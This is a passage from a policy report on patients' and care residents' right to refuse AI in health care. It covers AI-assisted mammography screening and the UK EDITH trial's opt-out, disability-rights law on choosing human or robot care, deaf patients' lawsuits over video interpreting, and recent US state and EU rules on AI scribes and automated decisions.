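Calculating what she does give up requires the number of cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that the trial detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. The middle row of the table applies the two percentages to the standard group's total of about 6.8 cancers per 1,000 (5.0 at screening and 1.76 afterwards).

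| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI | What 1,000 refusers give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, as counted | 6.4 | 5.0 | 1.4 detections |
| Cancers found at screening, if both groups had the same 6.8 cancers | 5.4 | 5.0 | About 0.5 detections |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 1.55 | 1.76 | 0.21 extra cancers between screenings |

A patient who refuses AI gives up between a 1 in 2,000 and a 1 in 700 chance of having a cancer found at this visit that standard reading would miss. The two estimates differ because doctors found more cancers in total in the AI group, about 8.0 per 1,000 against 6.8, although random assignment should have made the groups nearly equal. Some women in the standard group probably had cancers that nobody had found yet. Some of the extra cancers in the AI group might never have caused harm, and some of the difference may be chance.

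The panel considers the extra detections a real benefit because most of these cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is encouraging, but a slow cancer that would never have troubled the woman could look much the same. The figures for cancers found between screenings are also uncertain. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a range for the difference from 0.28 more per 1,000 with AI to 0.70 fewer, and neither these figures nor the detection figures measure deaths.

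Refusing would not have spared a woman a false alarm either. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer.

This disadvantage is small, and it affects the woman herself. Adults may refuse far more valuable care, including chemotherapy. Reading by two radiologists without AI is also the current standard of care in Sweden and the UK, so nobody could call it futile or harmful. The answer might change if AI found nearly all cancers and unaided radiologists still found three-quarters.

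### What it costs everyone else

In the Swedish trial, AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. For 1,000 women, that means 1,120 readings instead of 2,000, or an average of 1.12 per woman instead of two. A woman who refuses AI still needs two readings, so she adds about 0.9 of a reading. If 10 women in 1,000 refuse, the radiologists' work rises by less than 1%. If 450 refuse, roughly the refusal rate for a fully explained AI scribe in the NYU survey, it rises by about 35%. A program can easily handle the first increase but might struggle with the second.

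This arithmetic assumes that the program still has enough radiologists who can read without AI. One respondent in the PEG-AI survey asked what would happen if AI reporting became normal and humans became "deskilled or not available". *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* similarly argues that a right to refuse is meaningful only if there is a clinically reasonable alternative. Maintaining that alternative costs money even in months when nobody refuses.

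Sometimes a hospital has no AI-free alternative to offer. Hatherley's examples are X-ray, MRI and ECG machines with built-in AI. A hospital would have to keep a second set of machines for patients who refuse, and the money would come out of other patients' care. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* adds that patients have never had much say in how a laboratory processes their samples. But Ploug and Holm's right is narrower than this objection suggests. Their 2023 paper describes it as a right to have physicians do all the diagnosing, and expressly excludes a right to avoid AI equipment altogether. A patient could then insist that a doctor interpret her MRI scan, but could not require the hospital to find a scanner without AI.

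### How the UK's EDITH trial handles refusal

The UK is now testing AI in breast screening on a much larger scale, and women can opt out. The EDITH trial has started in Cambridgeshire and will extend to 30 sites and nearly 700,000 women, according to *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (张, 2026), a report from the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The trial compares standard reading by two experts with two uses of AI. In one, the software looks for cancers the experts may have missed. In the other, it rates each mammogram first, and those with a low likelihood of cancer go to one expert instead of two.

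According to the University of Warwick's *Information for the public*, a woman can refuse AI by phoning or emailing the screening center, telling staff when she books, or telling them at the appointment, and she need not give a reason. Two experts will then read her mammogram without AI. If she waits until after the appointment, the software may already have been used on her images. The center can't undo that, but the researchers will leave her data out of the results.

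This is a good model in most respects. It gives women three easy ways to refuse, the last of them in person on the day, and those who refuse get the care they would have had anyway. An opt-in rule would be hard to justify in this case. Three minutes of conversation with each of the planned 660,000 women would take 33,000 hours of staff time, and women who never answered would lose whatever benefit the AI brings.

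It has two weaknesses that other services could avoid. First, the invitation letter carries only a link to the information, so a woman who doesn't open it may never learn that she has a choice. Second, a woman can join the National Data Opt-out, a register for people who don't want the health service to share their records for research and planning, but this does not stop AI from being used on her mammogram. Someone who registered years ago could reasonably believe that she had already said no to AI. Staff could prevent this by asking her when she books.

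Terms can also change. The 19 May version of the University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) promised that women's data would not be shared outside the UK. The current page allows the companies that developed the AI to connect from abroad to a UK-based system and look at data in it. A service that makes such a change after patients have accepted should tell them and let them decide again.

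Other screening studies have offered opt-outs. Women in the Swedish trial could opt out, according to its registry entry, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)*. An earlier British study let women withdraw up to three months after their visit, according to Imperial College London's *Artificial Intelligence in Mammography Study (AIMS) Detailed Study Information Leaflet*. Late withdrawal works for research images, but it can't undo a reading that has already influenced a diagnosis, so staff need to offer the choice before the scan when AI informs care.

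### A procedure for assigning notice, opt-out or opt-in

An opt-out and an opt-in differ only for patients who say nothing, so the choice between them should depend on which mistake would be worse for those patients. For a resident who says nothing, being strapped into a lifting robot she didn't want is worse than being lifted by two aides when she would have liked the robot. But with mammograms, a woman who says nothing is more likely to lose by missing the AI than by having it.

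A service can ask four questions about each use of AI:

1. **Does it touch, address or record the person?** If it handles her body, records a private conversation or monitors her in her bedroom, start with opt-in. If it only talks to her, start with notice and an opt-out that she can use at any moment.
2. **Does it shape a decision about her care?** If so, she should at least have notice, and normally an opt-out. If the decision takes effect before a clinician has reviewed it, use opt-in.
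3. **Can staff leave it out for her alone?** If they can't, notice is all the service can honestly offer. An opt-out that changes nothing is worse than none, because she will believe that it worked.
4. **What would her refusal cost other patients?** A high cost can reduce an opt-out to notice. It can never justify using a machine on the body of someone who has said no.

The table applies these questions to the five kinds of machine care. Nobody has tested the assignments as a set, and the law may require more in some places.

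| Use of AI | Touches, addresses or records? | Shapes a decision? | Can staff leave it out? | Cost to others | Assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Robots:** lifting or washing | Touches | Rarely | Yes | Two aides' time and strain on their backs | Opt-in |
| **Robots:** carrying dishes or supplies | No | No | From her room, yes | Small | Notice, and opt-out for her room |
| **Talking software:** booking and reminders | Addresses | Slightly | Yes, if staff still answer phones | Longer phone queues | Notice and opt-out |
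| **Talking software:** prescribing without prior review | Addresses | Yes | Yes | A clinician's time | Opt-in |
| **AI scribe** | Records | Through the note | Yes | The clinician's typing time | Opt-in |
| **Diagnosis and planning:** reading scans, suggesting diagnoses | No | Yes | Usually | Extra reading or thinking time | Opt-out |
| **Diagnosis and planning:** bed sensors | Records | Yes | Yes | More checks at night | Opt-in |
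| **Diagnosis and planning:** AI inside a scanner, or warnings that run on every record | No | Yes | No | A second system | Notice |
| **Office AI:** scheduling and billing | No | Rarely | Hardly | Extra office work | Notice |
| **Office AI:** sorting scans by urgency, handling insurance claims | No | Yes | Partly | Other patients' waiting time | Notice, and human review on request |

Opt-out for diagnosis is the most debatable of these. About half of the people in Verasight's poll wanted providers to ask permission each time, which an opt-out doesn't require. The effort of asking everyone justifies an opt-out in a screening program, but usually not in a consulting room. There an opt-out is only the minimum, and a doctor who wants to enter a patient's history into a program should ask first, since it takes only a sentence.

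If a resident doesn't say whether she wants a bed sensor, going without one may deprive her of something valuable, such as an alarm when she gets out of bed at night and falls. But she lives in the home, so staff can ask her again the next day and don't have to treat her silence as an answer. A default can't settle what to do for residents who lack the capacity to decide about a sensor.

The same device can require different safeguards depending on its use. When a video robot brings a specialist to a routine check, staff need only tell the patient and let him opt out. If a doctor plans to use the robot to tell a patient that he is dying, as one did with Ernest Quintana, someone should first ask the patient whether he agrees to it.

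### Emergencies and staff shortages

If an unconscious patient arrives with a suspected stroke and software can help read the brain scan faster, staff should use it and tell the patient afterwards, because they can't ask first and a delay could do permanent damage. If the patient's record contains an earlier refusal and a radiologist can read the scan just as fast, staff should honor the refusal.

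The emergency exception is for patients who can't answer in time. It doesn't apply to a patient who is awake, understands the choice and refuses, even if the refusal is inconvenient. Emergencies also call for more checking afterwards. Ploug and Holm note that doctors are more likely to defer to software under time pressure, when patients also have the least chance to object or seek a second opinion.

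Staff shortages are harder, because they can last for years. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* warns that the AI in the EDITH trial will not remove the immediate need for more radiologists. A screening program that plans to use AI with fewer readers should first work out how many it needs for the women who opt out, and keep that many working. Otherwise it creates a shortage and then cites that shortage as its reason for denying requests to opt out.

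A staff shortage can justify making a patient who refuses robotic care wait, provided that the wait is no longer than the work requires and is not a penalty. If only two aides are on duty in a care home at night and one of them is with a resident who has fallen, a woman who refused the lifting robot may have to stay in bed another twenty minutes. The aides may not use the robot on her just because it is available. If the waits become long or frequent, the home does not have enough staff to offer the choice it promised, and its managers need to hire more aides or tell people about the shortage before they move in.

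## Giving disabled and older people a real choice between human and machine help

The choice between human and machine help affects far more than one appointment, as refusing an AI scribe does, when someone needs help every day to get up, wash, eat and use the toilet. It shapes how she lives. Disability-rights advocates have long held that the person who receives such help should control who gives it, when and how. Where care robots are an option, that control must include choosing between a person and a machine.

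### Help as control over one's own life

The main legal text is the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities*, adopted in 2006. It binds the countries that have ratified it, which include nearly every country but not the United States. It covers many older people who need daily care, though not every older person.

Three articles of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities are relevant to this choice, although none mentions robots. Article 19 gives disabled people an equal right to live in the community, with the same choices as others and access to support that includes personal assistance. Article 25 requires health professionals to give them care of the same quality as others receive, on the basis of free and informed consent. Article 12 recognizes their legal capacity, meaning their standing to make decisions that others must respect,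 and obliges governments to provide the support they may need to use it.

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, a body of experts, monitors the convention and issues interpretations that guide governments and courts but don't bind them. Its *General comment No. 5* (2017) explains that people can live independently while relying on help. On this view, a man who needs someone to dress him is living independently if he decides when he gets up, what he wears and who dresses him. The committee also lists signs that a place is an institution, whatever its size, including rigid routines and having little say over whose help one must accept. A care home that put every resident in the lifting robot at 7:30 each morning would show both signs, however good the robot was.

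The committee defines personal assistance as human support that the disabled person directs. She controls the funding, which is based on an assessment of her own needs. She can employ assistants herself or buy the service from a provider, and she decides who helps her, how, when and where. Each assistant works for her alone unless she freely agrees to share.

The word "human" means that a government can't replace an assistant with a robot and still call the service personal assistance. The word may matter less than it appears to, because the committee's complaint was about providers who use the term "personal assistance" for services they control themselves. It also doesn't exclude people who prefer a machine. Article 20 of the convention requires governments to help disabled people get assistive technologies and "live assistance", both at affordable cost. Since the article lists the two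 together, offering one is a weak reason for withholding the other.

### Supporting a decision instead of making it

Choosing between human and machine help is harder for people who have trouble understanding the options or communicating their choice. Supported decision-making means helping them make and express their own decision instead of deciding for them.

Suppose a care home wants to know whether a woman with moderate dementia will accept a lifting robot. A nurse could let her handle the sling, show her the robot lifting an aide, and ask her in the morning, when she is most alert. Her niece might remember that the woman has always been afraid of heights. If the woman pushes the sling away on two different days and relaxes when aides lift her by hand, she has refused the robot. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities expects services to acknowledge and respect choices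 that people convey through facial expression, body position or sounds.

Under Article 12, this support must be free of conflicts of interest and undue influence, which is hard to ensure in a care home. The aide who explains the robot will have to do the lifting if the woman says no. Her son may be paying the bills, and the manufacturer's trainer wants the robot in use. The home can reduce the problem by letting her choose who helps her decide and recording who was in the room.

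Lawyers and doctors disagree about what to do when support isn't enough. In most countries, someone else may decide for a patient who lacks capacity, usually according to her best interests. In its first general comment, in 2014, the committee rejected this approach and told governments to replace substitute decisions with supported ones. When they can't establish what a person wants, they are to follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences. Canada and Australia had both said when they ratified the convention that they would keep some substitute decision-making. They probably couldn't avoid it entirely, because some people are unconscious or have left no sign of what they would want.

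The disagreement matters less when the choice is between a robot and two aides. Both approaches begin by finding out what the woman wants, and if two aides are available, it is hard to argue that her best interests require strapping her into a machine that frightens her.

### What two official bodies proposed in 2017

The Council of Europe is a human rights organization separate from the European Union. In April 2017 its Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, adopted Recommendation 2102, *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights*. Paragraph 9.4 proposes guidelines on recognizing several new rights, including the right of older and disabled people to choose contact with a human being instead of a robot in their care, and the right to refuse to be profiled or tracked.

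This did not create an enforceable right. The Assembly can only make recommendations to the Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments, and here it asked only for guidelines.

The Committee of Ministers of the Council of Europe replied that October that it agreed with the general thrust. On the care of older people, it only invited its human rights steering committee to consider the Assembly's concerns when the committee returned in 2018 to an earlier text on older people's rights. In comments published by the Council of Europe, the steering committee said only that it "could" do so. On disability, the ministers instead emphasized that disabled people should have access to care robots and benefit fully from them. The Council of Europe adopted a treaty on AI in May 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*, but the treaty contains no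 right to choose a human caregiver. Residents can't enforce paragraph 9.4 in court, though a care-home manager can cite it as a sign of what elected politicians thought reasonable.

Three months after the Assembly's statement, the United Nations produced a more detailed one. It came from Rosa Kornfeld-Matte, then the UN's Independent Expert on the human rights of older persons, who reported to the Human Rights Council. In *The impact of assistive and robotics technology, artificial intelligence and automation*, Kornfeld-Matte (2017) argued that autonomy includes the right to refuse a particular form of support, such as a robot. She argued that staff should get specific consent before every intervention, and that nobody else should consent on the older person's behalf. Because people's feelings about technology change, she thought they should be able to opt out at any time.

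She added that a person without viable alternatives has no real choice. Governments should therefore keep traditional care available and not disproportionately disadvantage people who prefer it. She warned against charging more for visits from medical professionals once remote services exist.

People also shouldn't be penalized for their choices. Kornfeld-Matte's example is a system that reports departures from expected behavior to caregivers, doctors or insurers. In its *Input for OHCHR annual thematic study* (2024), the older people's network AGE Platform Europe describes how this could work. A robot might let a man have a drink or skip a pill and then inform his family or his insurer, leaving him to face their disapproval or a cut in his cover. He was formally free to choose, but he may not feel free to make the same choice again. The concern isn't far-fetched, since the network also reports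 that many people in Europe already pay extra for not using digital services.

Kornfeld-Matte also says in her report that nobody should remove a device without the user's informed consent, especially a robot to which the person has grown attached. This rule would have helped the resident in James Wright's Japanese care home who would not eat or go to bed without her robotic seal. But it needs an exception for safety. If a lifting robot's motor starts to fail, staff have to stop using it whether or not the resident agrees. They should give her an explanation and a replacement she can accept, if possible before they take the old machine away.

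The ban on consent by others is also a problem when a person can't express any choice, even with support. Staff couldn't introduce a robot for her or take away one she already had. She would keep whatever arrangement she had when she lost the ability to decide, which might suit her badly. The committee's test, the best interpretation of what she would want, gives staff more guidance.

Like the Assembly's recommendation, Kornfeld-Matte's report is not binding. But she argued that the disability convention, which is binding, already forbids imposing robotic support on anyone, though she acknowledged that the convention's committee had not addressed the question. Seven years later, AGE Platform Europe was still warning of a growing risk that pressure and a lack of alternatives would leave older people unable to opt out. Kornfeld-Matte had complained that no treaty was devoted to older people's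 rights, and in April 2025 the Human Rights Council set up a working group to draft one.

### People who would rather have the machine

Some people want a machine for the same tasks that others least want to give it. Kornfeld-Matte notes that a person may prefer a machine for bathing or dressing because these tasks are intimate. A woman whose agency sends a different aide every week has to keep undressing in front of strangers. A man who needs the toilet at three in the morning may wait in discomfort because he doesn't want to call the night aide again. If he had a machine he could operate himself, he wouldn't have to ask for help.

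Kornfeld-Matte's evidence that such preferences are common is weak. To support her claim that people may prefer robots to humans in home care, she cites a 2013 Georgia Tech press release about a study of nurses and other care providers, who were choosing an assistant for themselves. More than half preferred a robot, but they thought humans were better suited to bathing, dressing and feeding patients.

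Older people gave similar answers in *Domestic Robots for Older Adults* (2014), for which Smarr and colleagues questioned 21 Americans aged 65 to 93. They preferred a robot for chores, handling objects and managing information, and a human for personal care. All of them lived independently, so most were probably imagining help they did not yet need. In the experiment by Schönmann and colleagues, people who did need nursing care were about as comfortable with a robot as with a human when they imagined being washed. A service cannot infer from these studies what a particular resident wants, but they suggest that it would be a mistake to assume she wants a machine for privacy or a person for dignity.

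Disabled people have argued both for and against technological help. A stroke in 2002 left Henry Evans, a Californian, paralyzed and unable to speak. He began working with roboticists in 2011, and by operating a robot through a computer, he was able to scratch an itch and shave his own face. The philosopher Ashley Shew, an amputee, is much more critical. In *Against Technoableism* (2023), she objects to enthusiasts who treat disability as a defect for technology to fix and don't listen to the people they are designing for. The two positions are compatible, because Evans wanted the robot and controlled it himself, while Shew mainly objects to technology that reflects other people's ideas of what disabled people need.

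A rule that protected only the refusal of machines would fail people like Evans. The clearest example is in a report for the Council of Europe's Assembly by the French politician Jean-Yves Le Déaut (2017). He proposed a choice between human contact and a robot, but he also wanted to limit robots to routine jobs and reserve emotional, intimate and personal care for people, to protect well-being and prevent the loss of social and emotional skills. These are reasonable concerns about a resident who sees nobody but machines. But the restriction would also take away the machine that washes a woman who wants to bathe alone and otherwise has plenty of company. The Assembly's paragraph 9.4 includes the choice but not the restriction.

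People can lose equipment even without such a ban. Suppose a care home must honor every refusal of its lifting robot but has no duty to keep it for residents who like it. If three residents refuse and one family complains, the manager's simplest way to avoid further trouble is to sell the robot. The home has honored every refusal, but a resident who used the robot to get up when she pleased now has to wait for two aides.

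The opposite mistake is to cut a person's human help once a machine takes over some of it. A woman with funding for 28 hours of assistance a week might get a machine that washes her, replacing 7 of those hours. If the funder cuts her to 21 hours and the machine later hurts her shoulder, she can stop using it only by going without a wash. Her right to opt out depends on getting those 7 hours back quickly. Letting her keep the hours for something else, such as going out, would be better still, because the machine also takes away 7 hours of company. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities holds that individualized services must not lead to a smaller budget or higher personal payments.

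A fair rule would treat a preference for human help and a preference for machine help alike. Staff would ask which the person wants for each task, and would not demand a better reason for one answer than for the other. A care home need not buy every robot a resident asks for, just as it can't promise her favorite aide at all hours. But if it already owns a machine that is safe for her, she should be able to use it, even if her daughter or the staff find the idea cold.

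### Deaf patients who refuse a video interpreter

American courts have not had to decide whether a patient may insist on a human instead of a care robot. They have dealt with a similar question about hospitals' use of video remote interpreting for deaf patients, in which an off-site sign-language interpreter appears on a portable screen. The interpreter is human, so a patient who refuses the service is objecting to communicating through a machine, as Ernest Quintana's family did.

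Federal rules require a hospital's communication with deaf patients to be as effective as its communication with everyone else. Under the rule for public bodies, reproduced by FindLaw, the provider must give "primary consideration" to the type of help the patient asks for. eCFR's *Effective communication for individuals with disabilities* applies the same standard to health programs covered by the Affordable Care Act's anti-discrimination rules, which include most hospitals because they take federal money. The National Association of the Deaf, an advocacy group, interprets this standard in *Video Remote Interpreting (VRI) in Healthcare Settings* as putting the burden on the provider, which must honor a request for an interpreter in the room unless it can show that video would be equally effective.

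The public-body rule also sets minimum standards for the video:

- The connection must deliver real-time, full-motion video without lags, blurring or irregular pauses.
- The picture must be sharp, and large enough to show the face, arms, hands and fingers of both people, whatever position the patient is in.
- The sound must be clear.
- Staff must have enough training to set up the equipment quickly.

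Even if the video fails, a relative or other accompanying adult may interpret only in an emergency when no interpreter is available, or when the patient specifically requests it, the adult agrees and the arrangement is appropriate. A child may interpret only in such an emergency.

Cheylla Silva and John Paul Jebian, who are both deaf, brought the leading case on faulty video interpreting in hospitals. They sued Baptist Health, a Florida hospital group, after dozens of visits. Silva testified that in April 2014 she came in because she could not feel her baby move, and the video "wasn't working at all". She demanded a live interpreter, but staff first asked for more time to set up the machine. When she had chest pains the following March, staff took more than an hour to get the video running, and meanwhile the nurses talked to her father. Jebian once arrived in severe pain with symptoms of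 kidney stones, and staff could not work out how to plug the device in.

The trial court ruled for the hospitals without a trial, reasoning that neither patient could show a wrong diagnosis or other medical harm, or say exactly what they had failed to understand. The federal appeals court reversed that ruling. Writing for the court in *Silva v. Baptist Health South Florida, Inc*, Ebel (2017) pointed out that a deaf patient can hardly recount a conversation she couldn't hear. The proper test was whether the lack of suitable help had impaired the patient's ability to exchange medically relevant information with staff. A hospital could fail this test even if its doctors had learned the main symptoms and conveyed the discharge instructions, because hearing patients also get to discuss their medical history, side effects, costs and other possible treatments.

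Jebian had begun refusing the video before staff tried to set it up. The court did not hold this against him, because a jury could find that he reasonably expected another failure. Care services could adopt the same principle. A resident whom the lifting robot has twice left hanging shouldn't have to try it a third time before staff accept her refusal.

Still, the court did not give deaf patients a right to an in-person interpreter whenever they ask. It applied the rule for private facilities, under which the hospital must consult the patient but makes the final decision, as long as the method it chooses is effective. Video that worked was therefore adequate, even for a patient who would have preferred a person. The judges acknowledged evidence that the video had worked properly on four of Silva's visits, for complaints such as stomach pain and heartburn.

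Ineffective communication is enough for a court order to change the hospital's practices, but patients seeking damages must also show "deliberate indifference", meaning that the hospital knew a violation of their rights was substantially likely and failed to act. In a later appeal, the court also revived Silva and Jebian's damages claims. Law Street Media's *11th Cir. Rules Hospitals Must Face Unreliable Disability Accommodation Claim* reports the court's reasoning that a pattern of ignoring unreliable equipment could violate the law.

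Courts have decided other cases based on what the hospital knew. *Francois v. Our Lady of the Lake Hospital* (Southwick, 2021) describes Damian Francois, a deaf man who could barely read and did not get an interpreter in the room until the sixth day of his stay at a Louisiana hospital. According to Justia's *Francois v. Our Lady of the Lake Hospital, Inc* (2021), he lost because the evidence did not show that the hospital actually knew he needed one, though a jury could have found that it should have known. By contrast, Mealey's (2023) reports that another appeals court revived the claims of a deaf man who had repeatedly asked for an in-person interpreter and got only faulty remote equipment for three days. A written record of each request therefore protects the patient. It also lets busy night staff see that the patient has refused before.

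Even a patient who wins a lawsuit may receive little money. In a decision published by FindLaw, a federal trial court allowed no damages for emotional distress and only nominal damages for plaintiffs who could prove intentional discrimination. Fear of lawsuits therefore gives hospitals little incentive to keep interpreters available.

This precedent would most help people who refuse a care robot because it doesn't work for them, such as a man with slurred speech whom a telephone agent can't understand. It would do much less for someone who refuses a machine that works. A court can ask whether medical information got through, but there is no similar test for being washed. If "effective" only meant clean, a competent washing robot would always pass, even if the resident found it humiliating. A care service that borrows the test has to count fear, pain and embarrassment as failures too.

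An administrator in the Silva case also testified that because of the video technology, the hospitals had "largely moved away from using in-house interpreters". When the screen froze, the patient had to wait for an interpreter from outside. If a care home bought lifting robots and then let its aides go, its residents, including those who liked the robots, would face the same wait when a robot broke down.

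## Checking what the law requires

A service that honors refusals often does more for patients than the law requires. American states enacted seven laws on the use of AI in clinical care in the first half of 2026, according to Manatt Health's count. Only three require a patient's consent, and all three concern psychotherapy. The two that cover AI scribes in ordinary medical visits require notice but not consent.

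The best place to start finding out what a refusing patient can claim is the enacted text of the law, rather than a summary. A legislature's website normally has a history page for each bill, which shows whether the governor signed it and when it takes effect. The version to read is marked "enrolled" or "act". The important passage covers what the clinician must do when the patient says no. Without such a passage, that law gives the patient no right to refuse, although an older law on recording, data or touching may.

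### How Louisiana's consent bill became a notice law

Stephanie Berault, a Louisiana state representative, filed a bill on AI scribes in February 2026. As introduced, the Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 475* (2026) required health professionals to get a patient's verbal consent before recording any part of a visit for AI transcription. If the patient did not consent, the professional had to continue the visit without it. This opt-in gave patients a real alternative, since they would have seen the same doctor at the same appointment.

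On April 8, the House Committee on Health and Welfare removed both the consent requirement and the patient's option to opt out, and approved the bill 10–0. The amended version from the Louisiana Legislature lists these changes. The amended bill required professionals only to tell patients about the recording before it began. The House passed this version 97–0. In May the Senate added a paragraph on violations and passed the bill 35–0. The House accepted the change, and the governor signed the bill on June 2.

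The Louisiana Legislature's *Act No. 649* (2026) has been in force since August 1. A professional who records without telling the patient may face discipline from a licensing board, but is immune from civil liability except for gross negligence or willful misconduct. A patient whose doctor simply forgot to mention the AI scribe can therefore complain to the board but can't expect damages.

If the doctor does mention it and the patient asks to have it switched off, the act doesn't require the doctor to agree. Louisiana's general recording law doesn't help the patient either, because it requires only one party's consent, and the doctor can give it. The law firm AGG's *Louisiana Requires Verbal Disclosure Before AI-Assisted Recording of Patient Encounters* advises health organizations to decide in advance whether patients may opt out. The patient's best option is to ask for that policy, since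 her claim depends on it.

The committee removed the consent requirement from the bill in April, but the official history page, the Louisiana Legislature's *HB475* (2026), still describes the bill as requiring providers to obtain consent, and the law firm Phelps Dunbar lists the act as a "consent requirement". A clinic that relied on these descriptions would ask permission unnecessarily, which does little harm, but a patient might expect a protection that the law doesn't provide.

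### Rhode Island's missing opt-out

Rhode Island's new law on AI scribes has also been described misleadingly, this time by its own sponsor. In the Rhode Island General Assembly's press release *Law sponsored by Sen. Lauria, Rep. Tanzi requires disclosure of AI use* (2026), Senator Pamela Lauria said the bill ensured that patients would be notified and "have the option to opt-out if they are not comfortable". Lauria is also a primary care nurse practitioner and may have been describing what a considerate clinician would do.

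Rhode Island's enacted section on AI documentation gives patients no way to opt out of the recording. It requires providers and facilities that use AI to document visits to notify patients of that use and to review the AI's notes for accuracy afterwards, according to the full text reproduced by Data Protection Report, a legal blog. The earlier version, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Use of Artificial Intelligence by Healthcare Providers Notification Act* (2026), required only the notice.

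The section also doesn't specify when the notice must be given. Louisiana's act requires it before recording starts, but a Rhode Island clinic could argue that a line in the visit summary is enough. The section also doesn't apply to other uses of AI, such as reading X-rays. A patient can show her doctor the senator's statement, and many doctors would probably respect it, but a court would start with the words of the act.

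A second Rhode Island law, in force from January 2027, covers companion software, which simulates a lasting human-like relationship with the user. According to Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026), the operator must remind users at the start and every three hours afterward that they are not communicating with a human. These reminders could matter to a care-home resident who talks to a companion app all afternoon. Violations can cost up to $15,000 a day. Software used solely for customer service is exempt, so the law probably doesn't cover a clinic's AI booking agent.

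### Consent in psychotherapy

Legislators have been more willing to require consent when AI listens to therapy. Colorado's law, in force since August 2026, requires the therapist to explain the AI and its purpose in writing and get written consent before using it to record or transcribe a session. Maine's law, in force since July, also requires consent, along with a more detailed written notice. Manatt Health reports that the notice must cover how the therapist will store and retain the session data, whether anyone will use it for training, and how it will be deleted when the services end. These details address the concerns of patients in the NYU survey who did not want a scribe's vendor to have their data.

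Rhode Island's therapy law is harder to apply because two law firms describe it differently. Nixon Peabody reads it as requiring written consent for AI that gives a therapist supplementary support in a recorded session, which would include an ordinary AI scribe. Manatt Health says the requirement applies to AI companions and tools that simulate emotional attachment. A therapist who always asks for written consent complies on either reading. The law exempts tools that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared.

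All three laws also prohibit some uses of AI even when the patient wants them. In Colorado and Maine, a licensed professional may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. This protects people who would be too timid to object to a chatbot. But if a man finds it easier to talk about his drinking to software than to a person, his therapist can't provide that, even at his request. Legislators may have good safety reasons for the ban, but it does not protect his choice.

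Colorado's therapy law is separate from the state's better-known general AI law, which regulates automated technology in important decisions about people. The legislature rewrote the general law in May 2026 and exempted organizations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, and their contractors. HIPAA covers most hospitals, clinics and health insurers. The exemption doesn't apply when they use the technology for employment decisions or to decide whether a patient qualifies for financial help. So a Colorado patient may have a claim if software turns down her application for charity care, but usually not if it helps to diagnose her.

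Patients may get a human decision on insurance coverage without having to refuse AI. Alabama and Minnesota now prohibit insurers from using AI to deny coverage without human review, and Colorado and Georgia will do so from January 2027. Such laws suit office AI, which patients can rarely refuse.

### What California gives patients, and what it nearly gave them

Since 2025, California has required clinics to disclose when they use generative AI to write or speak to a patient about her health (AGORA, *California Assembly Bill 3030*, 2024). The message must include this disclosure and clear instructions for contacting a human. On a phone call, the disclosure must come at both the start and the end.

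The law doesn't apply to messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed, or to messages about appointments, billing or other clerical matters. A telephone agent that explains a blood test result must therefore tell the caller how to reach a person, but one that only books her next visit need not. Even when the law applies, the person she reaches may be any appropriate employee, and there is no deadline for answering, so a two-day wait would technically comply. A service that wants to offer a real alternative needs to set its own time limit.

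In 2026 the legislature sent Governor Gavin Newsom a bill with much stronger protection. GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026) gives the text, which would have required consent before AI recorded or transcribed a therapy session or an assessment of whether someone needed therapy. Consent had to be explicit, informed, voluntary, documented and revocable. Accepting general terms of use or closing a pop-up window would not have counted. Patients who refused would have kept all their rights to care.

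The bill passed the Assembly 74–1 and the Senate 40–0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026), but Newsom vetoed it on September 30. The physician Azra Bihorac writes in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) that Newsom objected in his veto message to the breadth of the restrictions, including the requirement that a professional approve routine screening decisions, and invited further work. By Bihorac's account, the consent rules were not the main problem. A clinic can still adopt the bill's very clear definition of consent as its own policy.

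Newsom signed a different bill the same day, and the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) presents it as a way to keep people at the center of health care decisions. The bill mainly protects clinicians. Under GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), a clinic must take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed providers can use their own judgment when AI informs a patient's care. The clinic also may not have AI alone perform clinical work that legally requires a license. The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026). It should take effect on January 1, 2027.

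The new law doesn't give patients a right to refuse AI, but it may help them indirectly. A patient who asks her doctor to plan her treatment without the software is more likely to get her wish if the clinic can't make the doctor follow the software's recommendations. The law might still let the clinic require the doctor to run the software first. Newsom also vetoed a bill that would have protected clinicians from retaliation for overriding these tools, so a doctor who often agrees to such requests has to rely on older employment law if the employer objects.

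California's recording law gives patients a much stronger claim against AI scribes than HIPAA does. It requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to being recorded, and a person recorded without consent can sue for $5,000 per violation. Patients have already sued under it, and some dispute chart entries that say they consented. HIPAA lets patients ask a provider to restrict how it uses their information, but the provider can usually refuse.

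### European data law and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, is closer to a right to refuse. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

An organization may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a national or EU law authorizes it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Even then, the decision may use health data only if the person has explicitly consented or if a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Both cases require safeguards.

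Suppose an app in Ireland prescribed acne cream without a doctor's review, as Nolla's may eventually do in Utah. It would use health data to make a decision that probably counts as significant, so unless a special law allowed this, each user would have to opt in by giving explicit consent. A user who had consented could still contest the decision, give her side and ask for a human to intervene.

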